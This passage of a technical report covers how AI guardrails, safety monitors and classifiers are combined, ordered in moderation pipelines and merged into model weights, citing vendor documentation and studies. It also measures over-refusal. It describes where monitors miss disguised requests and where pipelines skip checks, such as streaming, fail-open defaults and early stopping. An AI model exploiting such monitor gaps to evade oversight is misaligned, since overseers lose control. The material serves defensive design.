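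A guardrail's refusals are easy to separate from the model's own when one runs the system oneself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message in place of the model's answer. Each refusal therefore has one source. A program can count the guardrail's blocks by searching for the exact message, and a judge can then look for the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guardrail's share of refusals is its blocks divided by all refusals.

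This share varied enormously with what the guardrail could read. The researchers tested one text guardrail with harmful requests and two models:

- When the request was in an image, which the guardrail could not read, its share was 0%.
- When it read the disguised request that the user had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 requests, and the model refused 34 to 44 of the rest. The guardrail's share was 41% to 45%.
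- When the test gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guardrail would see, its share was 99%.

In another comparison, one system refused all 100 harmful requests, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. The other system refused 91 of 100, and the guardrail produced none of them. Replacing the model would probably do little harm in the first system but could make the second unsafe.

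The share does not show what would happen without the guardrail, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Suppose a guardrail blocks 10 of 100 harmless requests, and the model alone would have declined 6 of those 10. Removing the guardrail would then give users only 4 more answers. Measuring this requires running the model without the guardrail on the same requests.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared how well seven monitors catch harmful requests that the model refuses and those that it answers. The monitors check requests before the model answers, and the study used 647 requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. With indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that the model refused, but only 4% of those that it answered. All seven monitors did better on the refused requests at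 every level of bluntness. A guardrail's score on a standard test therefore overstates what it adds, since the model would have refused many of the requests it catches anyway.

### Scores, votes and escalation

A veto blocks a response if any guardrail's score reaches its threshold, while a scoring rule combines the results of all the guardrails. The table uses invented scores from three guardrails that each rate responses for threats from 0 to 1. It compares a veto that blocks if any score is at least 0.8 with a scoring rule that blocks if the scores add up to at least 1.5.

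| Response | Scores | Veto | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on how to "kill" a frozen program | 0.85, 0.10, 0.10 | Blocks | Passes (1.05) |
| A veiled threat | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | Passes | Blocks (1.80) |
| A threat in slang that one guardrail recognises | 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 | Blocks | Passes (1.15) |

Adding the scores corrects both of the veto's errors but introduces a new one, because the two guardrails that don't recognize the slang outweigh the one that does. Scores should be added only when the guardrails detect the same kind of problem. A low score from a privacy guardrail doesn't show that a response is free of threats, so each value still needs its own threshold.

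*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots that uses a running risk score. Drawing on earlier literature, Patil estimates that each layer would wrongly flag between 0% and 3.5% of harmless queries. If every layer could block a query by itself, about 7.8% of harmless queries would be wrongly blocked. In the actual design, three of the layers only add to the risk score, and another runs only on risky queries. If 30% of those three layers' flags lead to a block, as Patil assumes, the estimate falls to about 2.6%. It would be 1.2% if the proportion were 10%, and 4.0% if it were 50%. No one has measured these rates in a deployed system, and the calculation treats the layers as independent.

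Patil also simulated four of the layers on 1,436 scripted scenarios. The layers flagged 13.8% of the harmless scenarios, but only 2.9% were blocked when a block required further evidence. The paper's 72.9% detection rate for harmful scenarios counts flags, not blocks. Comparing it with the 2.9% makes the design look better than it is, because requiring further evidence can also let harmful queries through.

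A vote is a simpler alternative. If a response needs flags from at least two of five independent guardrails, each with 2% false alarms, the stack wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless responses, compared with 9.6% under a veto, where any one flag blocks. If each guardrail misses 20% of harmful responses, 0.7% of them get through, compared with 0.03% under a veto. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proves more generally that false alarms fall exponentially as voters are added, as long as the number of flags required stays a fixed share of the voters and that share exceeds each voter's false-alarm rate. The proof assumes roughly independent errors, but the paper's voters are detectors attached to different layers of one model, which may well make the same mistakes. If all five guardrails always erred together, the stack would have the error rates of a single guardrail under either rule.

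Escalation sends a suspicious response to a better check instead of refusing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. In one version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that took roughly three times as much compute to run. Because a flag from the first classifier did not trigger a refusal, the researchers could set that classifier to flag generously.

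Under escalation, unlike a veto, the system blocks a response only if both stages flag it. Its false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed the second stage's, but a harmful response passes if either stage misses it. If the stages independently miss 5% and 20% of harmful responses, the system misses 24%. The first stage must therefore miss very few, and Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests.

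The final system's first stage uses the model's own activations, and its second stage combines that signal with a separate classifier's score. The two signals were complementary, so the combination was more robust than either alone. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier Anthropic system. Escalation accounts for only part of the improvement, because the newer classifiers also read each response together with the user's request.

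### When another guardrail is worth adding

Correlated errors weaken the case for layering without defeating it. Adding a second guardrail to a veto reduces the share of harmful responses that pass by

p₁ × (1 − q),

where p₁ is the first guardrail's miss rate and q is the share of those misses that the second guardrail also misses. This is positive whenever the second catches anything that the first lets through. Even the two overlapping judges in Yang's study show the benefit, since the second caught 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that the first had missed. That is much less than independence promised, but it still halves the number that get through.

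A guardrail's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. Yang compared how many dangerous actions different additions caught after a stack of three judges had missed them, counting only outright blocks as catches. The fixed rules caught 17 to 28 more actions, depending on which three judges were used, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extra package of rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges had already stopped every additional action it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it still caught two or three that each set of judges had let through.

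A harder test for a new guardrail is whether it works better than lowering the threshold of an existing one, which also catches more but raises more false alarms. Karne compared the two on 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor let 153 of them through, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding a second monitor, with either one able to veto, reduced that to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. Lowering the first monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 1.8% reduced the number to 116, so most of the improvement did not require a second monitor.

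When Karne held the total false-alarm rate at 1%, no pair in which either monitor could veto a request did better than the best monitor alone. Averaging two monitors' scores did better for only one of the 21 pairs, which let 133 requests through. Using all seven monitors let 184 requests through, more than the best one alone. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent, so the extra monitors took up part of the 1% false-alarm allowance without catching many more requests.

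Yang and Karne reach different practical conclusions partly because Yang's figures for what each addition caught leave out false alarms, whereas Karne's comparison sets the level of false alarms in advance. Karne also included no fixed rules, only classifiers, language-model guards and monitors based on the model's activations. A builder with one good language-model guardrail would therefore probably gain more from adjusting its threshold, or from adding a different kind of check that takes little compute, than from adding a second guardrail of the same type. The exception is a value that no existing guardrail covers, since adjusting the threshold on a toxicity filter will not make it detect a leaked address.

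## Ordering the steps of a deployed moderation pipeline

After choosing guardrails for a deployed product, builders have to decide where each one runs in the pipeline, alongside steps that mask text, rewrite it or ask the model to try again.

### One response from start to finish

Suppose an online pharmacy uses a typical moderation pipeline, and a customer gives her name and email address and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets.

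| Step | What it does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mask the request | Replaces the customer's name and email address | The question, with placeholders |
| 2. Check the request | Passes or blocks it | The same question, or a refusal message |
| 3. Generate | The model drafts an answer, using the pharmacy's internal documents | A draft that includes a pharmacist's private mobile number |
| 4. Mask the response | Replaces the mobile number | The draft, with a placeholder |
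| 5. Rewrite | Adds a warning and the pharmacy's public advice line | A longer response |
| 6. Check the response | Passes it, blocks it or asks for a retry | The response, a refusal message or a new draft |

The advice line reaches the customer because step 5 adds it after masking. If step 6 triggers a retry, the new draft has to go back through step 4. A retry that went straight to step 6 would skip masking, and the new draft could contain the same mobile number.

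Blocked text can also reach the model on a later turn, because a chat product usually resends the conversation history every turn. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail library therefore advises developers to add a message to the history only after it has passed the guardrails.

Some products offer more places to intervene. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* lists five stages in its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, covering the user's message, retrieved documents, the dialogue, the use of tools and the response. The guardrails, or "rails", on the message and the response can alter text as well as reject it. Rails on retrieved documents could have removed the pharmacist's number before the model received it.

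### Early stopping

Many pipelines stop when a step blocks the text. In an example from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, a failed check makes the bot refuse and ends the flow. The software company WSO2 sells a gateway, a program that sits between an application and the models it uses. According to WSO2's *Policy execution order* (updated in August 2026), a step in this gateway can answer the user immediately, and the gateway then skips the remaining steps in that phase.

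Stopping the pipeline early saves time and money but leaves the log incomplete. In NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, the log has one entry for each rail that ran, with a flag showing whether that rail ended the request. A rail that never ran has no entry, so readers can easily mistake it for one that ran and found nothing wrong.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 responses, a privacy guardrail would flag 40 and a tone guardrail would flag 50, including 30 that both would flag. Either order blocks the same 60 responses. If the privacy guardrail runs first, the log shows 40 privacy violations and 20 tone violations. If the tone guardrail runs first, the log shows 50 tone violations and 10 privacy violations. A builder who read the second log might conclude that the model rarely leaks private data.

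One way to get complete counts is to run every guardrail without letting any block. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this "detect mode" in *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. But even a mode that never blocks can leave gaps. LiteLLM, another gateway, can scan requests and responses purely for the log. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, if the scan of the request fails, the gateway by default skips the scan of the response, even though the user still receives it. The log then has no verdicts on the answers to the most suspicious requests.

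A pipeline can also stop early by letting text through. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets users arrange guardrails in order and choose what happens when each one passes or fails. The "allow" action ends the flow, so no later guardrail runs. In one example, which uses the escalation design described earlier, text that passes a fast filter is allowed immediately, and only text that fails goes to a stricter filter.

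Another LiteLLM example runs the same guardrail a second time if it fails, in case the failure came from a temporary fault such as a timeout. However, the second run may miss a real violation that the first run caught. If the guardrail's verdict varies at random and it catches 90% of violations on each run, the two runs together block only 81%.

### Running steps at the same time

A pipeline responds faster if its steps run in parallel, but this is safe only for steps that don't change the text. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that input rails that change text can give erroneous results when run in parallel because of race conditions, faults in which the result depends on which operation finishes first. It advises running those rails in sequence.

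Suppose one module masks a card number in a request while another corrects the spelling, and both start from the original text. If the system keeps whichever version arrives last, the card number stays in the text whenever the spelling module is slower. This fault is hard to reproduce because the same request can give a different result when the server is busy.

NVIDIA's newer documentation repeats the warning, but only for input rails. Output rails can also change text, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be safer. NVIDIA recommends parallel execution for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. Parallel execution may not speed up checks that need a lot of processing on the same machine.

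LiteLLM's simple policies run all guardrails in parallel, and any failure blocks the request. Its ordered flow runs them in sequence, with a setting that passes masked text to the next step. The order matters when one guardrail masks something that another would block. According to LiteLLM's documentation, editing a guardrail, even just its description, no longer changes the order in which guardrails run. In older versions, such an edit could therefore have changed the outcome.

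TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* documents a fuller arrangement:

1. Guardrails that edit the request run one after another, in an order the builder sets.
2. The model starts on the edited request while read-only guardrails check it. If a check fails, the gateway cancels the model's work.
3. Guardrails that edit the response run.
4. Read-only guardrails check the edited response.

OpenAI's library similarly masks private data before the model starts and, while the model runs, checks for attempts to manipulate it. Neither company reports an experiment comparing this order with others, but the order should prevent race conditions because no step reads text that another is still changing.

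### When the product sets the order

WSO2's gateway runs steps in the listed order on a request and in reverse on a response. Suppose a builder lists a masking step first and a privacy check second. On a request, the check reads masked text. On a response, the check runs first and may block text that masking would have made acceptable. Swapping the steps fixes the response order, but the check then reads the unmasked request. Each step runs only in the phases it supports, so the builder can avoid this problem by using separate steps for requests and responses.

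The gateway also has two chains of steps. WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes a "proxy" chain, intended for company-wide rules, and a "provider" chain for one model provider. The proxy chain runs first on requests and last on responses, so company-wide guardrails check requests before any provider-level edits and responses after them. For streamed responses, which reach the user piece by piece, the document instead puts the proxy chain first. A builder who uses streaming should test which order applies.

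Cloudera, a data-management company, sets the order of the steps, and the builder can't change it. In its *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, a request goes through a keyword filter, masking, the builder's own code, a judge of tool results and a judge of the request, in that order. After the model answers, masking runs again, followed by the builder's own code, a judge of any tool calls and a judge of the response.

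In this order, the builder's own code runs after masking, so the crisis helpline in the report's opening example would have been preserved if that code had added it. Private data that the code adds by mistake would also reach the final judge unmasked. The judge skips raw tool calls, so it would not catch private data that the model sends to another program.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, checks a request against all its policies in parallel. It then checks the response and can replace it with a fixed message or mask parts of it, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. AWS does not document an order for the policies that check the response, so a builder should not rely on one. Masking is available only for sensitive information, while other policies can block or only detect. AWS also updates the models behind these policies automatically, which can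 change a stack's behavior even if its builder changes nothing, so it recommends continued testing.

### One combined check in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's published guidance, avoids the problem of ordering its response checks by putting them all in one prompt. Testers who tried to make an early version misbehave had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could solve. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of its decision that July, compares three options:

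- A separate model call for each guardrail would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive, and might run into limits on use of the model.
- One call with a combined prompt would be faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and the complicated prompt might fail.
- A specially trained model could be accurate, but would need a large training set and later retraining.

The team chose the combined prompt, using GPT-4o, because tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost than separate calls and the team had a deadline for a live pilot. The record includes no accuracy figures, so the decision is better evidence that one call was practical than that it was more accurate. The team also acknowledged that it had not yet dealt with the order and relative importance of the guardrails, and that false refusals needed particular attention.

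The combined check was still in use in April 2026. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the model compares the answer with a numbered list of rules and returns the number of each rule the answer breaks. These numbers restore some of the transparency the team had given up. The check also avoids the gaps that early stopping leaves, because the model returns both numbers when an answer breaks rules 3 and 4. But all the rules share one prompt, so rewording one could change the model's verdict on another, and the team would need to retest the whole list after any change.

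*GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a separate check on requests that uses fixed patterns to detect email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If a question contains any of these, the system rejects it before storing it or sending it to a model. This protects more data than masking does, because nothing needs to be stored, but the user has to rewrite the question. If the patterns miss personal data, the department relies on the response check to refuse any answer that repeats it.

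The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an "ongoing tension" between safety and natural conversation. The service still has one layer of guardrails before the model answers and another afterwards.

### How AI companies layer checks on their own products

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks at three points. A language model first checks the request and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about safety policies, then checks all the text and images going into the image generator. The same safety model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

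OpenAI tested the whole system with requests designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two new image models, 77.0% of requests led to a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and the user would have seen a forbidden image in 1.09% of cases. That last figure was 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results combine all the layers, so they do not show how much each one contributed. They also do not include how many acceptable requests the system refused.

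In an older test of GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI (2025) compared a system that blocked requests and images with one in which the chat model could also refuse. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the score for avoiding unsafe images slightly, from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals much more, from 0.941 to 0.856. The test conversations came from people trying to get around the safeguards, so ordinary users would probably have met fewer refusals.

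Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also describes a layered approach: training the model to decline dangerous requests, running classifiers during conversations, and analysing patterns of misuse afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a biology classifier flags a conversation, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, rather than simply refusing. This is in effect a retry on a safer model. A builder who copies the design should run the second model's answer through the same response checks, since it is a new text.

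Google's Gemini image generator is an earlier example of two aims failing in one product. In February 2024, three weeks after Gemini began generating images of people, Google paused the feature because some images were inaccurate or offensive. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), describes two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suited requests such as someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for contexts that clearly called for specific people, such as historical scenes. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

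Google was pursuing variety and caution separately, and both went wrong at the same time. But Raghavan does not describe modules running one after another, so the case does not demonstrate an order effect, and a different order might not have helped.

Google brought back images of people later that year with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better evaluation sets, more adversarial testing and clear product principles. The feature returned first for paying subscribers using English, and it excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depictions of minors. Google did not explain the technical improvements in detail, so it is unclear which change addressed which fault.

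### Choosing an order

A builder can work out a sensible order from what each step reads and changes:

1. Separate the steps that edit text from those that only read it. Run the edits in sequence. Checks that read the same finished text can run in parallel.
2. Identify the checks that need the original text. A detector of manipulation may depend on the user's exact wording, and a check for lost facts needs the model's first draft. Run these checks on the company's own systems if the text contains private data.
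3. Mask the request before sending it to any model or outside service that should not receive private data.
4. After the model answers, run the rewriters before masking the response, because a rewriter can restore a private detail.
5. Add fixed, approved text, such as a helpline number, after masking.
6. Run a final read-only check on the exact text that the user will receive. Give the privacy check a list of approved public contacts, or it may block the helpline.
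7. If the final check fails, send a prepared message or allow a limited number of retries. Send each new draft back to step 4.

In the pharmacy example, this means splitting the original rewriting step. The rewriter adds the warning, the masking step runs, and then a simple program adds the advice line. The customer gets the public number even if masking removes every phone number it finds, and masking still removes a private number that the rewriter restores.

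The final check should not edit the response, because no later step would catch damage from its edits, such as the cut-off disclaimer in the earlier three-module example. The checks between rewrites described earlier help to find which step caused a fault, but they do not replace the final check.

The builder must also decide what happens when a guardrail fails to run. By default, OpenAI's library lets the text through. The gateway from Redpanda, a data-streaming company, rejects the request if it cannot complete a check. TrueFoundry lets the builder choose. Letting text through keeps the product available during an outage, but it also means a strict requirement goes unenforced whenever the guardrail's supplier has a fault.

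Masking private data in the pipeline does not necessarily keep it out of the logs. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* says that if a customer turns on Bedrock's logging of model calls, the logs keep the original request even when a guardrail masks it. The guardrail's report also contains the private data it detected. The guardrail's filter does not check what the model sends to tools. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes the reverse, a mode that masks the logs but leaves the live request and response unchanged. A builder therefore has to decide separately who may receive private data during the conversation and who may read it later.

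### Delay and exposure

Suppose masking the private data in a request takes 0.05 seconds, checking the request takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes 3 seconds to respond. Running all three in sequence takes 3.35 seconds. Masking first and then running the check alongside the model takes 3.05 seconds. Running all three at once would save only another 0.05 seconds, but the model would receive every customer's private data. The table lists the main choices.

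| Choice | Delay | Exposure of private data |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the request before the model starts | Adds the masking time | The model receives only what masking missed |
| Check the request before the model starts | Adds the checking time | The model never receives a blocked request |
| Check the request while the model runs | Usually none | The model receives requests that the check later blocks |
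| Mask the response after the last rewriter | Adds the masking time | Earlier steps handle unmasked text |
| Check the whole response before showing it | The user waits for the whole response and the check | The user sees only what the check passed |
| Show the response in checked batches | A shorter wait for the first words | The system cannot recall earlier batches |
| Show the response while checking it | None | The user may see private data before the check ends |
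| Retry after a failed check | Adds another generation and all later steps | Logs may keep the failed draft |

The order of read-only checks usually has little effect on delay, because most texts pass the first check and need the second too, whichever runs first. If check A takes time a and blocks a share p of texts, and check B takes time b, running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average. Suppose A takes 10 milliseconds and blocks 1% of texts, while B takes 500 milliseconds and blocks 5%. The average is then 505 milliseconds with A first and 509.5 with B first.

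Escalation saves much more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two-stage system described earlier adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

Streaming forces the sharpest choice between delaying text and showing it before it has been checked. By default, Bedrock holds each piece of a response until its guardrails have scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a faster mode that shows text immediately and scans it in the background. In this mode, users may see inappropriate text before the scan finishes, and Bedrock cannot mask private data. Redpanda's gateway checks most streamed responses in batches, and if it blocks a batch, the user still has the earlier ones.

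Streaming can also change which steps run. TrueFoundry's gateway does not apply response guardrails to streamed responses, so a builder who turns on streaming to make a product feel faster also turns off response masking and the final check. In WSO2's gateway, a single step that does not support streaming makes the whole chain wait for the complete text, so adding one guardrail can remove streaming's speed advantage.

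## Merging value-specific adapters into one model

Running separate modules in sequence takes time, and a later module can spoil an earlier one's edits. A builder can avoid both problems by merging the modules into the model's weights before deployment. But the weight changes can still interfere with one another, and order matters again if the builder merges them one at a time.

### Adding weight changes

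Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ its weights after training for value i. The weight change for that value is Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which for a LoRA adapter is the product AB introduced earlier. The merged model is

θ = θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ,

where wᵢ sets the strength of each change and so acts as a priority between the values. A sum comes out the same in any order, so a builder who merges everything in one step has no order to choose. The changes can still interfere because they all act on the same weights, and training for safety may move a weight that helpfulness relies on.

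Suppose a model has only two weights. Training for helpfulness changes them by (0.8, −0.4), and training for safety changes them by (−0.2, −0.6). The table shows three ways to combine the changes.

| Method | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Add both in full | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Average them | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| TIES, without trimming | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Adding both adapters in full partly cancels the changes to the first weight and moves the second weight further than training on either value did. Averaging them avoids this overshoot but keeps less than half of helpfulness's change to the first weight. If helpful answers depend on that weight rising by at least 0.5, the averaged model will no longer produce them.

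*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method to reduce this kind of cancellation. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) explains, the method first sets small changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes that have that sign. In the example, the total for the first weight is 0.6, and only helpfulness raises that weight, so TIES uses its change of 0.8. The total for the second weight is −1.0, and both values lower that weight, so TIES averages their changes to get −0.5.

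Merging discards the safety adapter's change of −0.2 to the first weight. If refusing dangerous requests depended on that change, the merged model would be less safe than a model using the safety adapter alone.

TIES picks the sign with the larger total, so the strength of each value's training affects which value's change it keeps. If longer training made safety's changes five times larger, they would be (−1.0, −3.0). The total for the first weight would then be −0.2, and TIES would discard helpfulness's change instead of safety's. A builder can therefore unintentionally prioritize one value over another through a training setting.

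### Merging one model at a time

Order matters again when a builder adds values one at a time. If the builder averages a helpfulness model with an honesty model, and later averages the result with a safety model, the final weights are 1/4 for helpfulness, 1/4 for honesty and 1/2 for safety. With five values, the last would have half the weight and the first two only 1/16 each. *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) describes how information from earlier models gradually fades because each step builds on the previous merged model.

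The effect of merging order is easy to correct when averaging. If the builder gives the existing merged model two thirds of the weight and the new model one third, all three values end up with equal weight in any order. TIES has no such simple correction. Suppose helpfulness, honesty and safety change one parameter by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.6. Merging all three together gives −0.45, but merging them in two steps can give three different results, depending on which two are merged first.

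| Merged first | Result | Added last | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.5 | Safety | −0.6 |
| Helpfulness and safety | −0.6 | Honesty | −0.45 |
| Honesty and safety | −0.45 | Helpfulness | 0.5 |

The order determines even whether the weight rises or falls.

Some methods favour the earliest models instead. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) tested a method that removes the part of each task's weight change that overlaps with other tasks' changes. On eight image-classification tasks, removing each task's overlap with all the others gave an average score of 88.03%. Adding tasks one at a time, and removing only the overlap with those already merged, gave 69.64%. In this second version, later tasks lost whatever overlapped with earlier ones, while the earliest lost almost nothing. The resulting model scored 99.59% on handwritten digits,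 an early task, but 36.14% on recognising scenes, a late one.

Merge order can also make a large difference in language models. *SimMerge* (2026) merged three models at a time, changing only the order of the models and keeping the sequence of merging methods fixed. It measured how much each merged model closed the performance gap between an auxiliary model and an expert. An order chosen by a trained selector closed 11 more percentage points of the gap than a random order on multilingual tasks, and 47 more on code.

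Other results suggest that builders can often ignore order. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the spread in loss between orders for a 32-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.086 with one model merged to 0.015 with eight. The first figure partly reflects the choice of models, because with only one merged, the order just determines which model that is. The paper reports little benefit from choosing an order once six or more models are merged, but a product with three or four values falls below that threshold. *BACAM* (2026), a method for merging AI agents one at a time, kept the standard deviation between orders to about two percentage points or less on each task.

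The simplest precaution is to keep every original adapter and merge them all again in one step whenever a value is added. This takes little storage because adapters are small.

### Merging models or mixing data

*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced weight averaging as a way to combine different objectives. A developer trains one model for each reward, then averages their weights in whatever proportions suit the product. With three values weighted in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible combinations. Training a separate model for each would take 66 runs, whereas a rewarded soup takes three. The paper also presents the method as a way to serve people with different opinions and to make the choice between objectives more transparent.

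The main alternative to merging is to train one model on data for all the values. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two using ten preference datasets sorted into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained one model on each group and combined the five models using 12 existing methods and a new one called RESM. For data mixing, they trained a single model on data selected from all the groups, and tested three ways of selecting it. They changed all the model's weights instead of training adapters, so the results are indirect evidence about adapters.

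The table shows their main results for Llama 3 8B. The overall gain is the average percentage improvement across the three values.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 59.07 | – |
| Best data mix | 60.35 | 55.60 | 73.21 | 10.16% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.93 | 57.55 | 70.47 | 9.60% |
| TIES | 58.78 | 54.33 | 59.10 | 0.49% |
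| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 78.60 | 13.00% |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 79.60 | 14.97% |

TSVM splits each layer's weight change into components, keeps the largest, and makes the components from different models perpendicular before adding them. RESM builds on this by varying how many components it keeps in each layer and how much each model counts. (The two harmlessness tests for the best data mix average 71.1, not the 73.21 in the paper, so its overall gain was probably nearer 9%.)

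The harmlessness column is misleading because it averages a test of how safely the model answers harmful requests with a test of how often it answers harmless ones. RESM raised the score for answering harmless requests from 26.97 to 69.27, but its safety score fell slightly, from 91.16 to 89.92, so merging mainly reduced false refusals. If harmlessness meant only the safety test, the overall gain would be about 2.9% for RESM, 2.5% for the best data mix and 1.3% for TSVM, and merging would have almost no advantage over mixing data.

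The gains were also much smaller on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model: 3.36% for RESM, 1.53% for the best data mix and 0.04% for a plain average. Every merging method lowered that model's honesty score. Training for honesty alone had raised it from 62.17 to 65.20, while training for harmlessness alone had lowered it to 59.00. TIES did better than the plain average on Mistral but much worse on Llama, so a method's ranking on one model does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

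### Training on data where the values agree

*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data to reduce interference before merging. The same pair of responses can have different winners under different values, as with the Reddit summaries discussed earlier. Training one adapter on such pairs pushes the weights in a direction that harms another value.

For each pair, a reward model for each value scores both responses. The gap gᵢ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, after adjusting the scores to a common scale. For n values, the consistency of the pair is

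(g₁ + … + gₙ) / (√n × √(g₁² + … + gₙ²)).

Consistency is the cosine of the angle between the vector of gaps and the line on which all gaps are equal. Gaps of (1, 1) give a consistency of 1, gaps of (1, 0.2) give 0.83, and gaps of (2, −1) give 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the first two response pairs and discard the third, because its rejected response scores higher on one of the values.

Xu and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on the remaining pairs, merged them using many weightings, and kept the merged models on the Pareto front. The table shows how filtering and merging contributed to one result. The scores come from reward models, and higher is better.

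| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness adapter, all data | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness adapter, all data | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| These two adapters merged | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness adapter, filtered data | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness adapter, filtered data | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| The two filtered adapters merged | 2.199 | 0.568 |

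Filtering the training data accounts for much of the improvement. The helpfulness adapter trained on filtered data beat the ordinary merge on both helpfulness and harmlessness on its own. Merging it with the filtered harmlessness adapter then made it more harmless without making it less helpful.

As the researchers raised the threshold, the merged models improved on both values, which moved the curve of available trade-offs up and to the right. The curve also became flatter, so a gain in harmlessness came with a smaller loss of helpfulness. But it became shorter too, because the adapters grew more alike and changing their weights made less difference. A company that wants both a very cautious children's tutor and a permissive research tool might no longer be able to get either one by adjusting the weights.

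Filtering also discards the examples in which the values conflict. The adapters learn what a good response looks like when the values agree, but they are trained on few cases in which one value has to take priority over another.

Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from merging. Let L be a loss, which is lower for a better model. If two models have weights λ and 1 − λ in the merge, then

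L(merged) ≤ λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂) + ½λ(1 − λ)C‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖²,

where C limits how sharply the loss can curve. The last term is the penalty for merging, and it depends on the distance between the two weight changes. Halving that distance cuts the maximum penalty to a quarter. The filtered adapters were indeed closer together than the ordinary ones. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, so adapters that are far apart may still merge well.

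### Measuring what survives a merge

An average score can hide serious damage to one value. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, measure how much of each adapter's benefit survives. If Uᵢ is a model's score on value i, the retention of adapter i after merging with adapter j is

[Uᵢ(merged) − Uᵢ(base)] / [Uᵢ(adapter i alone) − Uᵢ(base)].

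Suppose a base model scores 50 on safety, a safety adapter raises this to 90, and merging with a mathematics adapter lowers it to 70. The safety adapter has kept half of its 40-point gain, so its retention is 50%. If the mathematics score is 40 for the base model, 60 with the mathematics adapter and 58 after merging, the mathematics adapter's retention is 90%. The interference is asymmetric, because the mathematics adapter harmed safety more than the safety adapter harmed mathematics.

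The average here is 70%. Tang and colleagues also report the worst-affected task, because an average can seem acceptable even when the model is unfit to deploy, for example when it can still do mathematics but no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The same formula applies to a test in which Xu and colleagues merged adapters for three values. The table compares an ordinary merge with VC-Soup, using the adapters trained on unfiltered data as the reference for both.

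| Merge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% | −53% | 56% | 21% |
| VC-Soup | 109% | 38% | 109% | 85% |

The negative figure means the ordinary merged model was less harmless than the base model with no adapters. VC-Soup did much better, with an average of 85%, but harmlessness kept little more than a third of its benefit.

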